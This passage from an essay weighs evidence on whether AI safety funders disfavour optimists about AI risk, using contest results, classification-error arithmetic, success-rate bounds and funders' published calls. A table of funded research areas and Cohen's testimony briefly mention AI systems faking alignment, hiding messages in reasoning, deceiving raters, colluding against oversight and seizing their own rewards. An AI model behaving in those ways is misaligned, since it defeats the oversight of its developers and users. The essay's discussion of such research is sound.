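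But Wheaton explicitly leaves out systems he calls direct reward optimisers, which seek high scores in training by exploiting loopholes. When a reader of an earlier version asked about them, he said they were a much more plausible source of risk than deceptive alignment and that he had no strong intuition about how likely they were. His "less than 1%" is therefore not an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, and the right code for his view on that is *unknown*.

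Cohen's case is clearer. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025), an updated version of the winning essay, argues that an imitation learner, a system trained to predict what a human would do, is very unlikely to wipe out humanity. No human has ever gained total control over everyone else, so a system that did so would be a terrible imitation of a human, and training pushes it towards good imitation. But Cohen and Hutter also say in the introduction that there are types of AI "we should be worried about".

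The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) contains Cohen's testimony from 25 January 2023, seven months before the award. He said that superhuman AI "could kill everyone" and compared training it to training a bear with a bag of treats. The bear will probably take the bag, and a system that can seize control of its own rewards no longer has to do what people want in order to get them. When an MP asked whether this could realistically be a problem within, say, 30 years, Cohen said yes. He also told the committee that a system imitating a human would be no more likely to take over the world than the human it was imitating. The essay and the testimony are consistent because they concern different kinds of AI system.

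*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), published the year after the contest, proposed that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable AI systems that plan over the long term. The article came too late to be used in classifying the winner, but it confirms the classification. One of the prizes that look most like a reward for optimism went to someone who supports such a ban.

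On this evidence, the contest paid one person who was probably an optimist, one who was not, and six whose views are unclear. The probable optimist received $50,000 of the $225,000, or 22%, whereas classifying by title put the optimists' share at 61%. Further reading would surely identify some of the six as optimists, but how many is unknown.

### Why the contest is a poor guide to ordinary grants

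Open Philanthropy's essay contest rewarded entries that challenged its judges' views. According to the call for entries (Open Philanthropy 2023), two-thirds of a judge's assessment depended on whether the essay changed the judge's beliefs about when AGI would arrive or how dangerous it would be, and the other third on whether it clarified the concepts. The judges were Open Philanthropy employees, whose own estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe, if AGI came by 2070, ranged from about 5% to about 50%. An essay that told them what they already thought had little chance of winning. In the discussion after the results, Schukraft said it was not surprising that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than he and his colleagues were, since they had been looking for the best challenges.

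The prizes also paid for finished essays, whereas an ordinary grant pays for future work. The grantmaker has to trust the applicant to choose sensible questions and do the work well, so a funder can admire an opponent's essay without wanting to fund the opponent's future work. The judges said they did not endorse every argument or conclusion in the winning entries, and that they liked some entries for arguing crisply for conclusions they rejected. They could also imagine a different panel reasonably choosing different winners.

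The contest is still hard to reconcile with the idea that Open Philanthropy would never pay anyone to attack its views on AI. Schukraft described it as a way to push against groupthink among the staff. But he also said he expected most submissions to come from people who shared the staff's basic worldview, and he worried that judges might miss an excellent point from an outsider because they were unfamiliar with how outsiders argue. The organisers considered bringing in outside judges but decided against it.

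Open Philanthropy strongly encouraged contest entrants to post their essays on public forums, so a patient researcher could probably find many of the 129 losing entries and classify them by their views on AI risk. This is almost never possible with grant applications.

### What errors do to a rare category

Suppose 20 of a funder's 400 grantees are AI optimists. A coder correctly identifies 70% of the optimists but wrongly labels 5% of the other grantees as optimists. The coder would report 33 optimists, of whom 14 are optimists and 19 are not, so more than half of the reported optimists would be misclassified.

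The reported share is 8.25%, much higher than the true share, even though the coder labelled 375 of the 400 people correctly, or about 94%. The coder's kappa against the true labels is about 0.50, which is a better warning of the problem than the accuracy rate.

If the error rates are known, one can work backwards. The reported share consists of the optimists the coder caught plus the others the coder flagged by mistake. Solving for the true share gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

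true share = (reported share − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

Epidemiologists call the catch rate *sensitivity* and 1 minus the false-flag rate *specificity*. With the figures above, the result is (0.0825 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05) = 0.0325 / 0.65 = 5%.

The correction depends heavily on the assumed error rates. The same 33 reports imply a true share of optimists of 7.8% if the coder wrongly flags 3% of non-optimists, but only 0.4%, or about two people, if the coder wrongly flags 8%. To estimate the error rates, someone has to check a sample thoroughly, and a random sample of 200 grantees would contain only about ten optimists. If the coder caught seven of those ten, the real catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

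The formula also corrects only the total and doesn't identify which 19 of the 33 names are wrong. That matters if the analyst wants to compare how funders treat the two groups. Suppose the true optimists received $50,000 each on average and everyone else received $100,000. The people the coder labeled optimists would average about $79,000 and the rest about $99,000, so the $50,000 gap would appear to be about $20,000. Random errors like these tend to hide bias. Errors that depend on funding can make funders look biased when they aren't, for example if the coder reads funded people's work more closely because there is more of it online.

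Checking the flagged people is usually better than relying on the formula. There are only 33, and careful reading would remove the 19 mistakes. Finding the 6 optimists the coder missed means reading a random sample of the other 367 people or searching that group again with looser rules.

### Language models as coders

Classifying thousands of grantees by hand is slow, but a language model can read everything a person has published in a few minutes. Trace's AI-made tags sort grants by cause, so they don't show recipients' opinions. But a good deal of recent research covers *stance detection*, which means deciding from a text whether the writer is for or against something.

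The results are encouraging but limited. *Finding Common Ground* (2025) found that the best language models beat older systems on a standard collection of claims. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) had four graduate students label 40 statements as opposing, neutral or supporting. The researchers then compared each student's labels, and the model's, with the consensus of the other three students. The model did at least as well as the student in 150 of 160 comparisons (94%). But that figure counts ties in the model's favour, and the students were an easy standard to match, since all four agreed on only 15 of the 40 statements.

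*A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026) reports less favourable results for labelling by language model. Two people labelled the stance of 150 passages from news about the war in Ukraine and agreed on 86% of them (kappa 0.77). One of them and the language model phi-4 agreed on 73% (kappa 0.62). Phi-4 is a small model that Microsoft released in late 2024, so a current model would probably do better. The paper still suggests human review for subtle, high-stakes analyses, which would include labelling named people in a dispute about bias.

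Classifying a grantee is also harder than labelling a passage. A model could correctly label Cohen's essay as arguing for the safety of imitation learning and still put Cohen in the wrong category. To classify him correctly, it would have to find his testimony to MPs, check the date, and identify that the essay and the testimony are about different kinds of AI. Wheaton is harder still to classify, because the right answer is that he had not stated his view.

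*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) shows that under some conditions language models can predict a group's average opinion better than human annotators can, even annotators who belong to the group. In a study of bias, a model with this ability may assign a grantee at a safety organisation the view most common there, even if the grantee has never expressed it. Such labels would be right on average but would tend to miss the dissenters the study is trying to count.

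Models have often been trained on a well-known person's later writing. To limit this problem, the analyst should supply only texts from before the award, remove the names, and instruct the model to answer "unknown" unless it can quote a supporting passage. Running the same model twice does not replace two independent coders, because both runs will probably contain the same mistakes. Models from different companies are also trained on much of the same text, so high agreement between them may only reflect shared errors.

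Checking the models' labels against human ratings is therefore essential, and *Framing the Narrative* (2026) offers a good design to copy. Three people rated the same 200 texts, and the researchers compared their consensus with each of three language models and with the models' combined verdict. They chose the texts without regard to whether the models agreed on them, because a sample limited to texts on which the models agreed would have tested mostly easy cases. A study of grantees would also need to add likely optimists to its sample, or it would contain too few to measure what share of optimists the models identify.

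The best use of a model is probably as a first screen that flags too many grantees rather than too few. Suppose it flags 95% of the optimists among the same 400 grantees, but also 20% of the others. It will flag 95 people, only 19 of them optimists, so its labels would be too inaccurate to publish. But two people can read the work of 95 grantees much more carefully than that of 400, and if they make no mistakes they will find 19 of the 20 optimists.

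## Estimating bias without the rejected applications

In the earlier example, 20 of the funder's 400 grantees are AI optimists. Even if careful reading has identified them all, neither a critic nor a defender of the funder can know whether 5% is low or generous without some idea of how many optimists applied.

### The arithmetic behind a grantee list

Call a researcher *eligible* if the funder's rules allow it to pay for their work. Let E be the number of eligible optimists, A the fraction of them who apply, and S their success rate, the fraction of those applications that the funder accepts. The small letters e, a and s stand for the same quantities among everyone else. If each person applies at most once, the number of optimists who end up with a grant is G = E × A × S, and the number of other grantees is g = e × a × s. Dividing one by the other gives

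G / g = (E / e) × (A / a) × (S / s)

The odds that a grantee is an optimist equal the odds that an eligible researcher is one, times the ratio of optimists' to non-optimists' application rates, times the same ratio for success rates. The odds are the number of optimists per non-optimist, so 20 optimists among 400 grantees gives odds of 20 to 380, or 1 to 19.

The equation is arithmetic, so it holds for any funder. It also separates three effects that people often group together as "bias". Decision bias would lower S / s. Deterrence would lower A / a. A strict scope limit could lower E / e, because fewer optimists would have work that the funder is allowed to pay for. A grant database gives only G / g, and only after someone has classified the grantees by their views on AI.

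Now suppose that 1,900 people who are not optimists also applied, and that 380 of them got grants, a success rate of 20%. The 20 successful optimists could have come from groups of very different sizes:

| Optimists who applied | Optimists funded | Optimists' success rate | Compared with the others' 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 40% | Twice as high |
| 100 | 20 | 20% | The same |
| 200 | 20 | 10% | Half as high |

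The database would look identical in every row.

Knowing how many optimists are in the field is of limited help without knowing how many of them applied. Suppose there are 400 eligible optimists and 3,800 other eligible researchers, half of the others applied, and optimists make up 5% of grantees. If half of the optimists applied too, they succeeded half as often as everyone else. If only a quarter applied, the two groups succeeded equally often. The gap between optimists' 9.5% share of eligible researchers and their 5% share of grantees is real, but it could have arisen entirely before anyone at the funder read a proposal.

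Decision bias concerns equally good proposals, so even a known gap in success rates would not quite measure it. If optimists tend to send in weaker proposals, they will succeed less often even under a perfectly fair funder, and if they send in stronger ones, equal success rates could hide a bias against them. For Coefficient Giving, which finds most of its grantees itself, "applied" in the equation has to mean something like "came to the staff's attention", which is even harder to count.

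### Limits on the number of optimist applicants

In the example, the optimists' success rate divided by the others' is 100 / n, where n is the number of optimists who applied, so the dispute is over whether n was above or below 100. Without outside information, we know only that n was at least 20, since 20 optimists got grants. The ratio could therefore be as high as 5, and it has no useful lower bound.

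An upper limit on n, the number of applications from AI optimists, can be estimated from outside the database, and it sets a minimum for the ratio of their success rate to that of other applicants. AI optimists have argued their view in public, so an analyst could try to list all of those who do work the funder might pay for. If the list has 120 names and each person applied at most once, the ratio is at least 100 / 120, or 0.83. The optimists' success rate was then at least 16.7%, and the claim that they succeed half as often as others is false. But if each of them could have applied twice, the limit rises to 240 applications, the minimum ratio falls to 0.42, and the claim could be true.

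Evidence that more optimists applied lowers the upper bound on the ratio. If 30 optimists publicly say that the funder rejected them, at least 50 applied, and the ratio is at most 2. If 130 do, at least 150 applied, the ratio is at most 0.67, and the critic has shown from public information alone that optimists had a lower success rate.

These limits depend on an accurate count of the optimists who got grants. If better coding cut that count from 20 to 15, the break-even number of applicants would drop from 100 to about 74. The count also varies by luck. If 100 optimists applied and each had a 20% chance, they would usually get between 12 and 28 awards, so a count modestly above or below 20 would be weak evidence of bias.

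Funders that publish application numbers usually publish only the total, not the number from non-optimists. This makes little difference when few applicants are optimists. If 200 of 2,000 applications came from optimists, the ratio would be 0.47 instead of 0.5.

### What funders have published

The Long-Term Future Fund has been the most open about its acceptance rates. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (Bergal, 2023), written as Asya Bergal stepped down as chair, gives application and grant numbers for two periods. Bergal and colleagues published acceptance rates for a period that overlaps with those in her post. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) gives the rates for the following eleven months.

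| Long-Term Future Fund | Applications | Accepted | Success rate | Rate without desk rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 211 | 34 | 16% | Not given |
| March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | 30% | Not given |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | Not given | Not given | 37.4% | 50.0% |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 825 | 159 | 19.3% | 23.7% |

The rates for 2020 and for the year to March 2023 are grants divided by applications. The 30% and 37.4% rates cover mostly the same months, and probably differ because the 878 applications include some that people had withdrawn or managers had not yet decided, which would not count as refusals.

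A desk rejection is a refusal without a full review, and whether to include these refusals can change the estimate of bias. Some of the applications are plainly irrelevant, and one of the fund's managers gave the example of a homeless shelter. Including them lowers the success rate of "everyone else" and makes optimists look better by comparison. But if managers desk-rejected optimists' proposals as off-topic, leaving desk rejections out would remove the decisions that a critic wants to examine. An analyst should report success rates both with and without desk rejections.

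In the most recent period, one application in 5.2 succeeded. If an analyst found three optimists among the named grantees, optimists would have done worse than average if more than about 16 had applied, and better if fewer had. Nobody outside the fund knows whether 10 or 25 of the 825 applications came from optimists. The count of three could also be too low, because 25 of the 141 people the fund paid asked it to anonymise its report of their grant, and another 13 asked for no public report. If three of those 38 were optimists, there would have been six successful optimists, and optimists would have done worse than average only if more than about 31 had applied.

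The fund's standards also changed. Applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023, while the money available shrank (Bergal, 2023, *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*). Bergal estimated that the higher bar adopted at the end of 2022 would have excluded 28% of the grants made earlier that year. The bar kept rising until around September 2023 and was back to about its early 2023 level by spring 2024.

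A change in the funding bar over time can look like bias. Suppose 80% of optimists applied in the later period, when the success rate was 19.3%, and 80% of everyone else applied in the earlier one, when it was 37.4%. Even if managers treated the two groups identically within each period, 23% of optimists would succeed, compared with 34% of the others. "AI is easy to control" came out in late 2023, so optimists quite possibly became a visible group just as funding became scarcer. Success rates therefore have to be compared within each period.

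Some applications had no clear outcome. In 2023 the fund temporarily put on hold about the bottom 40% of the grants above its bar. One person commented under the April 2023 recommendations that they had applied at the end of April, emailed twice over four months, and received neither a notice nor a rejection. An optimist who got no reply could easily have taken the silence for hostility.

According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rules for 2026, over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a "Speculation Grant", an early award that guarantees a place in the round. An application normally needs a Speculation Grant to reach the evaluators, so this figure is not a success rate. The fund does not appear to publish how many applicants failed to get a Speculation Grant, or how many who got one received nothing more. *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications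 open* (2021) encouraged people to apply because the fund had "a relatively high acceptance rate", but gave no number.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists recommendations that went beyond the money Jaan Tallinn provided, to help other donors find projects. An analyst could classify the recipients and check whether optimists were more common among these recommendations than among the funded ones. Applicants whom no evaluator wanted to fund would still be missing.

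Coefficient Giving seems to have published no success rate for any of its AI safety calls for proposals. The closest figure comes from an old staff comment about a different programme, which funded efforts to build the community of people concerned with the long-term future. The programme had received 94 applications, about 24 of them irrelevant, and had accepted just under half of the relevant ones it had decided on. Muehlhauser said that Open Philanthropy declined the vast majority of "opportunities" it came across, but these may include projects that nobody submitted, so his remark can't be used as a success rate for applications.

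One funder's success rate cannot substitute for another's. The Future Fund, financed by the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, accepted about 4% of applications in 2022. A Long-Term Future Fund manager nonetheless thought the Future Fund's bar was, if anything, substantially lower than his own fund's in 2023, and attributed the low acceptance rate to the two funds drawing very different applicants.

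There is no public count of applications by the applicant's view of AI risk for any safety funder. There are also no public application totals for the two largest funders, and no public success rate for the Long-Term Future Fund after March 2024. EA Funds has promised quarterly reports on that fund's replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, with the first due before the end of 2026. The reports will break grants down by cause and size and include private grants in the totals. EA Funds has not promised a breakdown by applicants' views, which it would have to ask applicants about.

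The replacement also makes the older records harder to interpret. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that almost all the applications that applicants agreed to share went to Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several donors, including Tallinn and Moskovitz, fund projects together. Someone the old fund never paid may therefore soon appear as a Commons grantee. A researcher who treated this as a refusal followed by a new application would count one proposal twice.

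### Refusals by staff and refusals by donors

At Coefficient Giving, staff recommend grants and donors decide whether to fund them, so the success rate S is the share of proposals that staff recommend multiplied by the share of those recommendations that a donor accepts.

In the earlier case, 200 optimists applied and 10% succeeded, against 20% of everyone else. Perhaps staff recommended 25% of the proposals in each group, and donors accepted 80% of the recommendations for other researchers but only 40% of those for optimists. Or perhaps staff recommended 25% of other researchers' proposals but only 12.5% of optimists', and donors accepted 80% of the recommendations for both groups. The database would show the same 20 optimists either way, but any bias would be the donors' in the first scenario and the staff's in the second.

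For most of Open Philanthropy's history, the donor's decision probably mattered little. One critic who had discussed this with its staff recalled that the donor, Good Ventures, almost never turned down a recommendation. That changed in 2024, when Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of sub-causes, worth less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and by default stop expanding into new ones. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration, but Good Ventures decided not to fund it.

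Moskovitz defended the decision in an online discussion. He said every grant also used up his energy, attention and political influence, which were scarcer than money, and caused him stress. He had disagreed with the results of too many past grants to trust others' judgement by default, including Open Philanthropy's. He worried that research on digital minds would lead people to think that AI safety was about "Terminator scenarios". None of these reasons depends on how likely a grantee thinks a catastrophe is. But a donor who weighs how much trouble a grant will cause him could turn down an optimist or a pessimist for being outspoken.

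The dispute about conservative policy work shows how hard it is to tell where a refusal happened, even when both sides know the organisation well. Muehlhauser admitted that Good Ventures was reluctant to fund some of this work but denied that it avoided everything slightly right of centre. He said his team regularly recommended such work to other donors, with millions of dollars available, and he thought there were too few good projects. The critic replied that Good Ventures supplied at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, and that the other donors turned down most of what Open Philanthropy sent them, so a refusal by Good Ventures usually meant no money. Muehlhauser rejected the 95% figure for his own team, and the critic allowed that the share might be substantially lower in AI governance. Muehlhauser had himself written that the other donors decline most recommendations,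 but that in aggregate the recommendations often lead to funding.

The critic also pointed out that staff consider whether any donor is likely to fund a proposal before they spend time on it. If so, a donor's preference can produce what looks like a refusal by staff, with no record of a recommendation that the donor turned down. The two-stage calculation therefore separates staff and donor decisions more sharply than the actual process does.

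In October 2025 Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures was again open, case by case, to funding work on digital minds and a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy. A conservative optimist might therefore have had no chance of a grant in early 2025 but a fair chance a year later, even if nobody's view of AI risk had changed. Comparing Coefficient Giving's database with Good Ventures' tax returns might show which awards other donors paid for, but not which recommendations every donor declined.

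### What one refusal proves

Muehlhauser's warning that a refusal "says nothing about why" it happened is nearly right, because one refusal is only weak evidence of bias. Suppose a fair funder refuses 80% of optimists' proposals and a biased one refuses 90%. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance that the funder was biased should raise that to about 33% after learning that it refused a randomly chosen optimist's proposal.

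They would learn more from an award. It is twice as likely from the fair funder as from the biased one, so it should lower the 30% to about 18%. Defenders can usually name an optimist with a grant, but neither side picks its examples at random, and a hand-picked award rules out little beyond total exclusion. In the example with 200 optimist applicants, a funder that halved their chances would still have 20 successful ones to show to journalists. In the example with 100 applicants, a fair funder would have refused 80.

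A critic can answer that Muehlhauser's position makes the accusation impossible to prove or disprove. If a refusal is never evidence and only the funder knows the reasons, outsiders have to trust the funder. This is a fair complaint about individual cases, and telling people that their guesses are mostly wrong without giving the right answers does not resolve it. But many refusals together can be evidence when the group is complete. If ten optimists are known to have applied and all failed, that result is about three times as likely from the biased funder as from the fair one. If thirty applied and all failed, it is about 34 times as likely. These figures hold only if the group includes every optimist who applied, or at least if nobody chose its members because they failed. Funders could easily compile such a group, and outsiders can sometimes do so by asking.

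Many refusals have nothing to do with the applicant's opinions. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 654 applications and 42 grants for Scott Alexander's programme. He told the other 612 applicants that many of them had great ideas he could not fund for "contingent reasons", such as a conflict of interest, a lack of money, or too little time to evaluate the idea in enough depth. At the Long-Term Future Fund, the decision often depended on one manager, since by default only one looked at most applications, with Bergal as a second check. The fund also raised its bar for mechanistic interpretability, a branch of interpretability research, because other funders had started funding it. Several optimists work on interpretability, so a refusal in early 2024 could have resulted from the higher bar but looked like prejudice.

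Other reasons are harder to classify. Zhang and colleagues describe a grant for websites that introduce people to AI safety. One manager strongly supported it and two others doubted that it met the bar, but the grant passed a vote. The fund's general policy was to lean towards a grant when one manager was very excited and the rest were more or less neutral. This is a sensible way to find unusual successes, but it means that an applicant needs a strong supporter. An optimist may not find one among managers who all think the danger is serious, even if they all consider the proposal respectable. Optimists would then have a lower success rate even if no manager marked their proposals down.

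The Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators, whom it calls recommenders, vary even more. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows that the main group recommended $12,000 for PIBBSS, a research organisation that draws on biology and the social sciences, while a group concerned with freedom recommended $1,002,000. For SecureBio, which works on biological threats, the main group recommended $754,000 and the freedom group nothing. Some of this may reflect recommenders leaving a project to colleagues who were already funding it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has served as a recommender three times, writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025) that he could not seriously investigate all the promising applications and had to rely substantially on heuristics. He focused mainly on groups that help ensure "AI does not kill everyone". An optimist's proposal would have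 been competing against that priority, which he states openly and applies to everyone.

A single refusal would be much stronger evidence if it came with the proposal, the funder's written reason, and a similar proposal that the funder accepted at about the same time. No well-known AI optimist seems to have published such documents, or even a first-hand account of a safety funder rejecting their application.

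One detailed account of a refusal comes from Oliver Habryka, who is far from being an AI optimist. He is a Long-Term Future Fund manager and runs the organisation behind the web forum LessWrong. Habryka has written that Open Philanthropy refused to fund his work on new grantmaking programmes and repeatedly discouraged him from doing it, which he saw as a failure to build a more varied set of funders. Another participant in the discussion thought the refusal natural, since Tallinn was already the obvious person to pay for the work. Habryka replied that he had wanted to attract further donors, but he agreed that Open Philanthropy's reasoning was "not a crazy decision". Moskovitz said he was sorry if Open Philanthropy had dissuaded him. People disagreed about what the refusal meant even though the applicant, the project and the donor were all public.

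The lack of accounts from rejected optimists is weak evidence that few applied. Optimists by definition write in public, so if 80 of them had been refused, a few would probably have complained under their own names. But people who hope to apply again, or who would rather not advertise a failure, have good reason to keep quiet. Without named refusals, the lower limit on the number of optimist applicants remains the number who won grants.

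## Who applies for safety grants, and who does not

Optimists can be underrepresented among a funder's grantees even if the funder treats every proposal fairly. In the earlier case of 400 eligible optimists and 3,800 other eligible researchers, optimists made up 9.5% of eligible researchers but 5% of grantees. This could happen without biased decisions if 100 of the optimists and 1,900 of the others applied, and the funder accepted 20% of each group.

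Before applying, a person has to know about the money (or the funder has to know about them), think their work fits, want to do that kind of work, and be willing to ask. With invented figures, the loss might build up like this:

| | Optimists | Others | Optimists' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 400 | 3,800 | 9.5% |
| Know of the money, or are known to the funder | 300 | 3,230 | 8.5% |
| Think their work fits | 240 | 2,850 | 7.8% |
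| Want to do that work | 140 | 2,280 | 5.8% |
| Apply | 100 | 1,900 | 5.0% |
| Win a grant | 20 | 380 | 5.0% |

In these figures, the largest drop in the optimists' share, from 7.8% to 5.8%, comes from optimists who did not want to do the work, and the funder bears little responsibility for that. Different figures in the middle rows could make fear the cause of the largest drop without changing the first or last row.

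### Being known to the funder

Most safety money never goes through an open application, so a researcher whom no grantmaker has heard of can compete for only a small part of it. Coefficient Giving finds most of its grantees itself, and the *AI safety funder bulletin* describes similar practices at several other large funders. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, had no call open on 1 November 2026. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, does not respond to most proposals. The Astralis Foundation, which funds work in Asia and Europe, takes no unsolicited requests, and the OpenAI Foundation has no way to apply for AI safety money. The bulletin expects all the funders in its table to give $1.85 billion in 2026. Those it marks as open to general applications account for about $142 million of that, or less than 8%. These figures are rough, and Coefficient Giving also runs calls for particular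 kinds of work.

Muehlhauser described the alternative, which he called "active grantmaking", in a job advertisement in late 2025. Coefficient Giving's staff decide what organisation ought to exist, look for someone to found it, and persuade that person to take the money. He said they did this because funders receive no promising applications for most of the work they would like to see done.

Grants have since become quicker. Coefficient Giving now typically needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated the proposal. It approved the $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. It also encourages existing grantees to ask for more, and gave Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, a $68 million renewal over three years, more than double what it gave over the previous four. These practices probably favour people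 the grantmakers already know. A grantmaker listing possible founders in a hurry will start with people whose work she has read or whom colleagues recommend. If most of her colleagues are worried about AI, the list will include few optimists, even if nobody has anything against them.

In June 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that was closing for lack of money, looked up the careers of AI safety grantmaking staff at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He found almost nobody who had made grants at a philanthropy outside effective altruism. A typical career went from safety research to running a small organisation in the movement, and then to grantmaking. He thought such people were more comfortable funding researchers, some of whom they knew personally, than political advocates. He sent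 the five funders an advance copy of his findings and said their corrections did not change his main point.

He had a grievance because the big funders had turned down his group. People from the same movement can disagree about AI, as the judges of the Worldviews Contest did. He was also not an optimist about AI, since he wanted more money for campaigns against superintelligence. But if favoring familiar people puts advocates at a disadvantage, it could easily do the same to optimists.

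He proposed publishing written scoring criteria in advance. A Long-Term Future Fund manager replied that no functional fund in the world had formal criteria, and that theirs deliberately chose managers with different principles. One commenter thought the problem was a mismatch of temperament, because the movement's funders were drawn to political neutrality while the most valuable work was becoming political.

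The dispute over conservative policy work raised the same problem. Muehlhauser said there was more money available than good projects to fund. His critic replied that Muehlhauser was "mostly not exposed to" the people who could do such work, partly because of earlier choices by Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Muehlhauser invited the critic to send those people to the open call. That was a reasonable answer, but a funder that receives few good proposals from a group cannot tell from its own files whether the group lacks qualified people or whether they just don't apply.

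Some funders have tried to reach a wider range of applicants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives about 40 people budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each for Speculation Grants, so an applicant may need to persuade only one of them. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to found AI safety organisations. According to Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, it is also using talent scouts, paying a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder, and holding pitch days with other organisations. Scouts and referrers also rely on people they know, so the applicants they find depend heavily on who they are. The call is also advertised in the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Request for Proposals*, on a site run for the movement, where an optimist outside it is unlikely to look.

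### The wording of the calls

Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical safety research, with about $40 million to spend over five months, was more open to optimists than its reputation might suggest. It listed 21 research areas, marked 8 as favourites and set a high bar for 3. The table sorts all 21 by whether an optimist could propose such work in good faith. The sorting is a judgement, and someone else might place an area or two differently.

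| Research areas | Could an optimist propose one in good faith? |
|---|---|
| Planting hidden behaviours in models and other stress tests (favourite); models that fake agreement with their training (favourite); hidden messages in models' written reasoning (favourite); whether models have stable goals; whether models can hide dangerous behaviour; models that trick their human raters; theory of how training shapes what models learn; conceptual work on the risks (high bar) | Yes. The answer could be reassuring, and an optimist may expect it to be. |
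| Inputs that make models misbehave (favourite); better ways to train models against such inputs (favourite); practical uses of interpretability (favourite); estimating rare misbehaviour (favourite); removing dangerous knowledge; monitoring a model's internal activity; finding how models represent concepts; toy models; reasoning in plain language; interpretability benchmarks; more transparent designs (high bar) | Yes. The work makes AI more reliable or easier to understand, whatever one thinks of catastrophe. |
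| Testing whether AI systems could work together against human oversight (favourite); new approaches to aligning superintelligence (high bar) | With difficulty. The work matters mainly if the danger is real. |

The earlier example of a proposal to plant a hidden goal in a small model and see whether ordinary training removed it would have fallen in one of the eight favourite areas. Wheaton's subject, the likelihood that AI systems will deceive their trainers, came under the theory of training. But optimists have mostly made their case in essays, and an essay on why a standard argument for catastrophe fails would have counted as conceptual work. Open Philanthropy advised applicants to avoid that area if they had another choice, though the Worldviews Contest had paid for such essays two years earlier. The high bar for conceptual work applied to pessimists' essays too.

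Open Philanthropy also warned that it might ask applicants to connect their proposals to its motivations. It was worried about AI agents of roughly human ability that develop goals of their own, and about superhuman systems for which current safety methods fail. An optimist could honestly offer to find out how likely the first scenario was. Open Philanthropy allowed for this by writing that research could "clarify" the likelihood of such failures, and that its reasons for expecting them were "plausible (but not conclusive)". But it said that making superhuman AI safe was unlikely to be "a straightforward engineering challenge". Pope and Belrose, who think engineers already have a lot of control over what they train, could have concluded that the funder had made up its mind.

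Starting an application would have taken little effort for any optimist who decided against it. The first step was a 300-word expression of interest, and Open Philanthropy aimed to reply within two weeks. It encouraged people who had "barely thought about" the topics to apply.

Project Tailwind is harder for an optimist to enter. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the program is for founders who want to take "a direct shot" at reducing catastrophic risk, and describes an automatic filter for submissions that are not directly related to catastrophic risks from AI. A submission could therefore fail before any grantmaker had read it, and the sender might never learn why, because Coefficient Giving does not expect to answer everyone. Anyone who calculates success rates for Tailwind must decide whether filtered submissions count as applications, as they must for the Long-Term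 Future Fund's desk rejections.

Still, an optimist could honestly propose some projects. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 1%, as Pope and Belrose did in 2023, can sincerely want to halve it, since half a percent of the world's population is about 40 million people. Another optimist might propose an organisation that tries to reproduce published demonstrations of dangerous AI behaviour and reports which hold up. That is directly related to catastrophic risk, so it would probably pass the filter. It is less clear that it would reduce the risk, though it could help funders spend money on real dangers. In *Build something important*, Coefficient Giving welcomes proposals beyond its own list of ideas if they could do more to reduce catastrophic risks than the ideas on it.

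The 2025 call offered grants of $50,000 to $5 million. Tailwind offers $200,000 to more than $200 million, so the largest sums now come with the narrower wording.

Funders may choose their cause, but a commenter who discussed *Democratising Risk* pointed out a difficulty in applying that choice. Suppose a funder pays only for work that accepts a starting assumption, such as that animals deserve moral consideration, and its staff check this by continually judging the researcher. The staff may gradually start to judge whether the researcher agrees with the staff's own conclusions from that assumption. Staff at a safety funder could similarly go from judging whether the work could reduce catastrophic risk to judging whether the researcher thinks the risk is high. An automatic filter that checks only a proposal's subject is cruder but less likely to make this mistake.

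### Lack of interest

Some optimists would not apply no matter how friendly the wording was. A person who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely has less reason to spend years trying to prevent one, and industry may pay better. No survey seems to have asked optimists whether they would take safety money, so the size of this effect is a guess. It is probably not small, but it probably doesn't explain everything, because safety funders pay for interpretability, Belrose's field, which an optimist can value for its own sake.

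Funders may also have influenced who is interested. Most of Open Philanthropy's AI money went to basic research and developing talent, so some of the 3,800 eligible non-optimists in the example would be people whose training a safety funder paid for. If such training attracts worried people, or makes people more worried, the 9.5% partly results from earlier grants. An analyst who treats it as the natural share of optimists in the field would miss a tilt that built up over a decade. But people who sign up for a course on AI risk were probably already more worried than average, and grant records cannot show how much the course added to their worry.

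### Deterrence

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp have given the fullest first-hand account of fear of funders. Their 2021 paper, *Democratising Risk*, criticised what they call the "techno-utopian approach". According to the 2024 book version, this approach defines existential risk by the loss of very large amounts of future value, not by human extinction. One reader noted that the paper treated stopping AGI development as an option, which few AI optimists would want.

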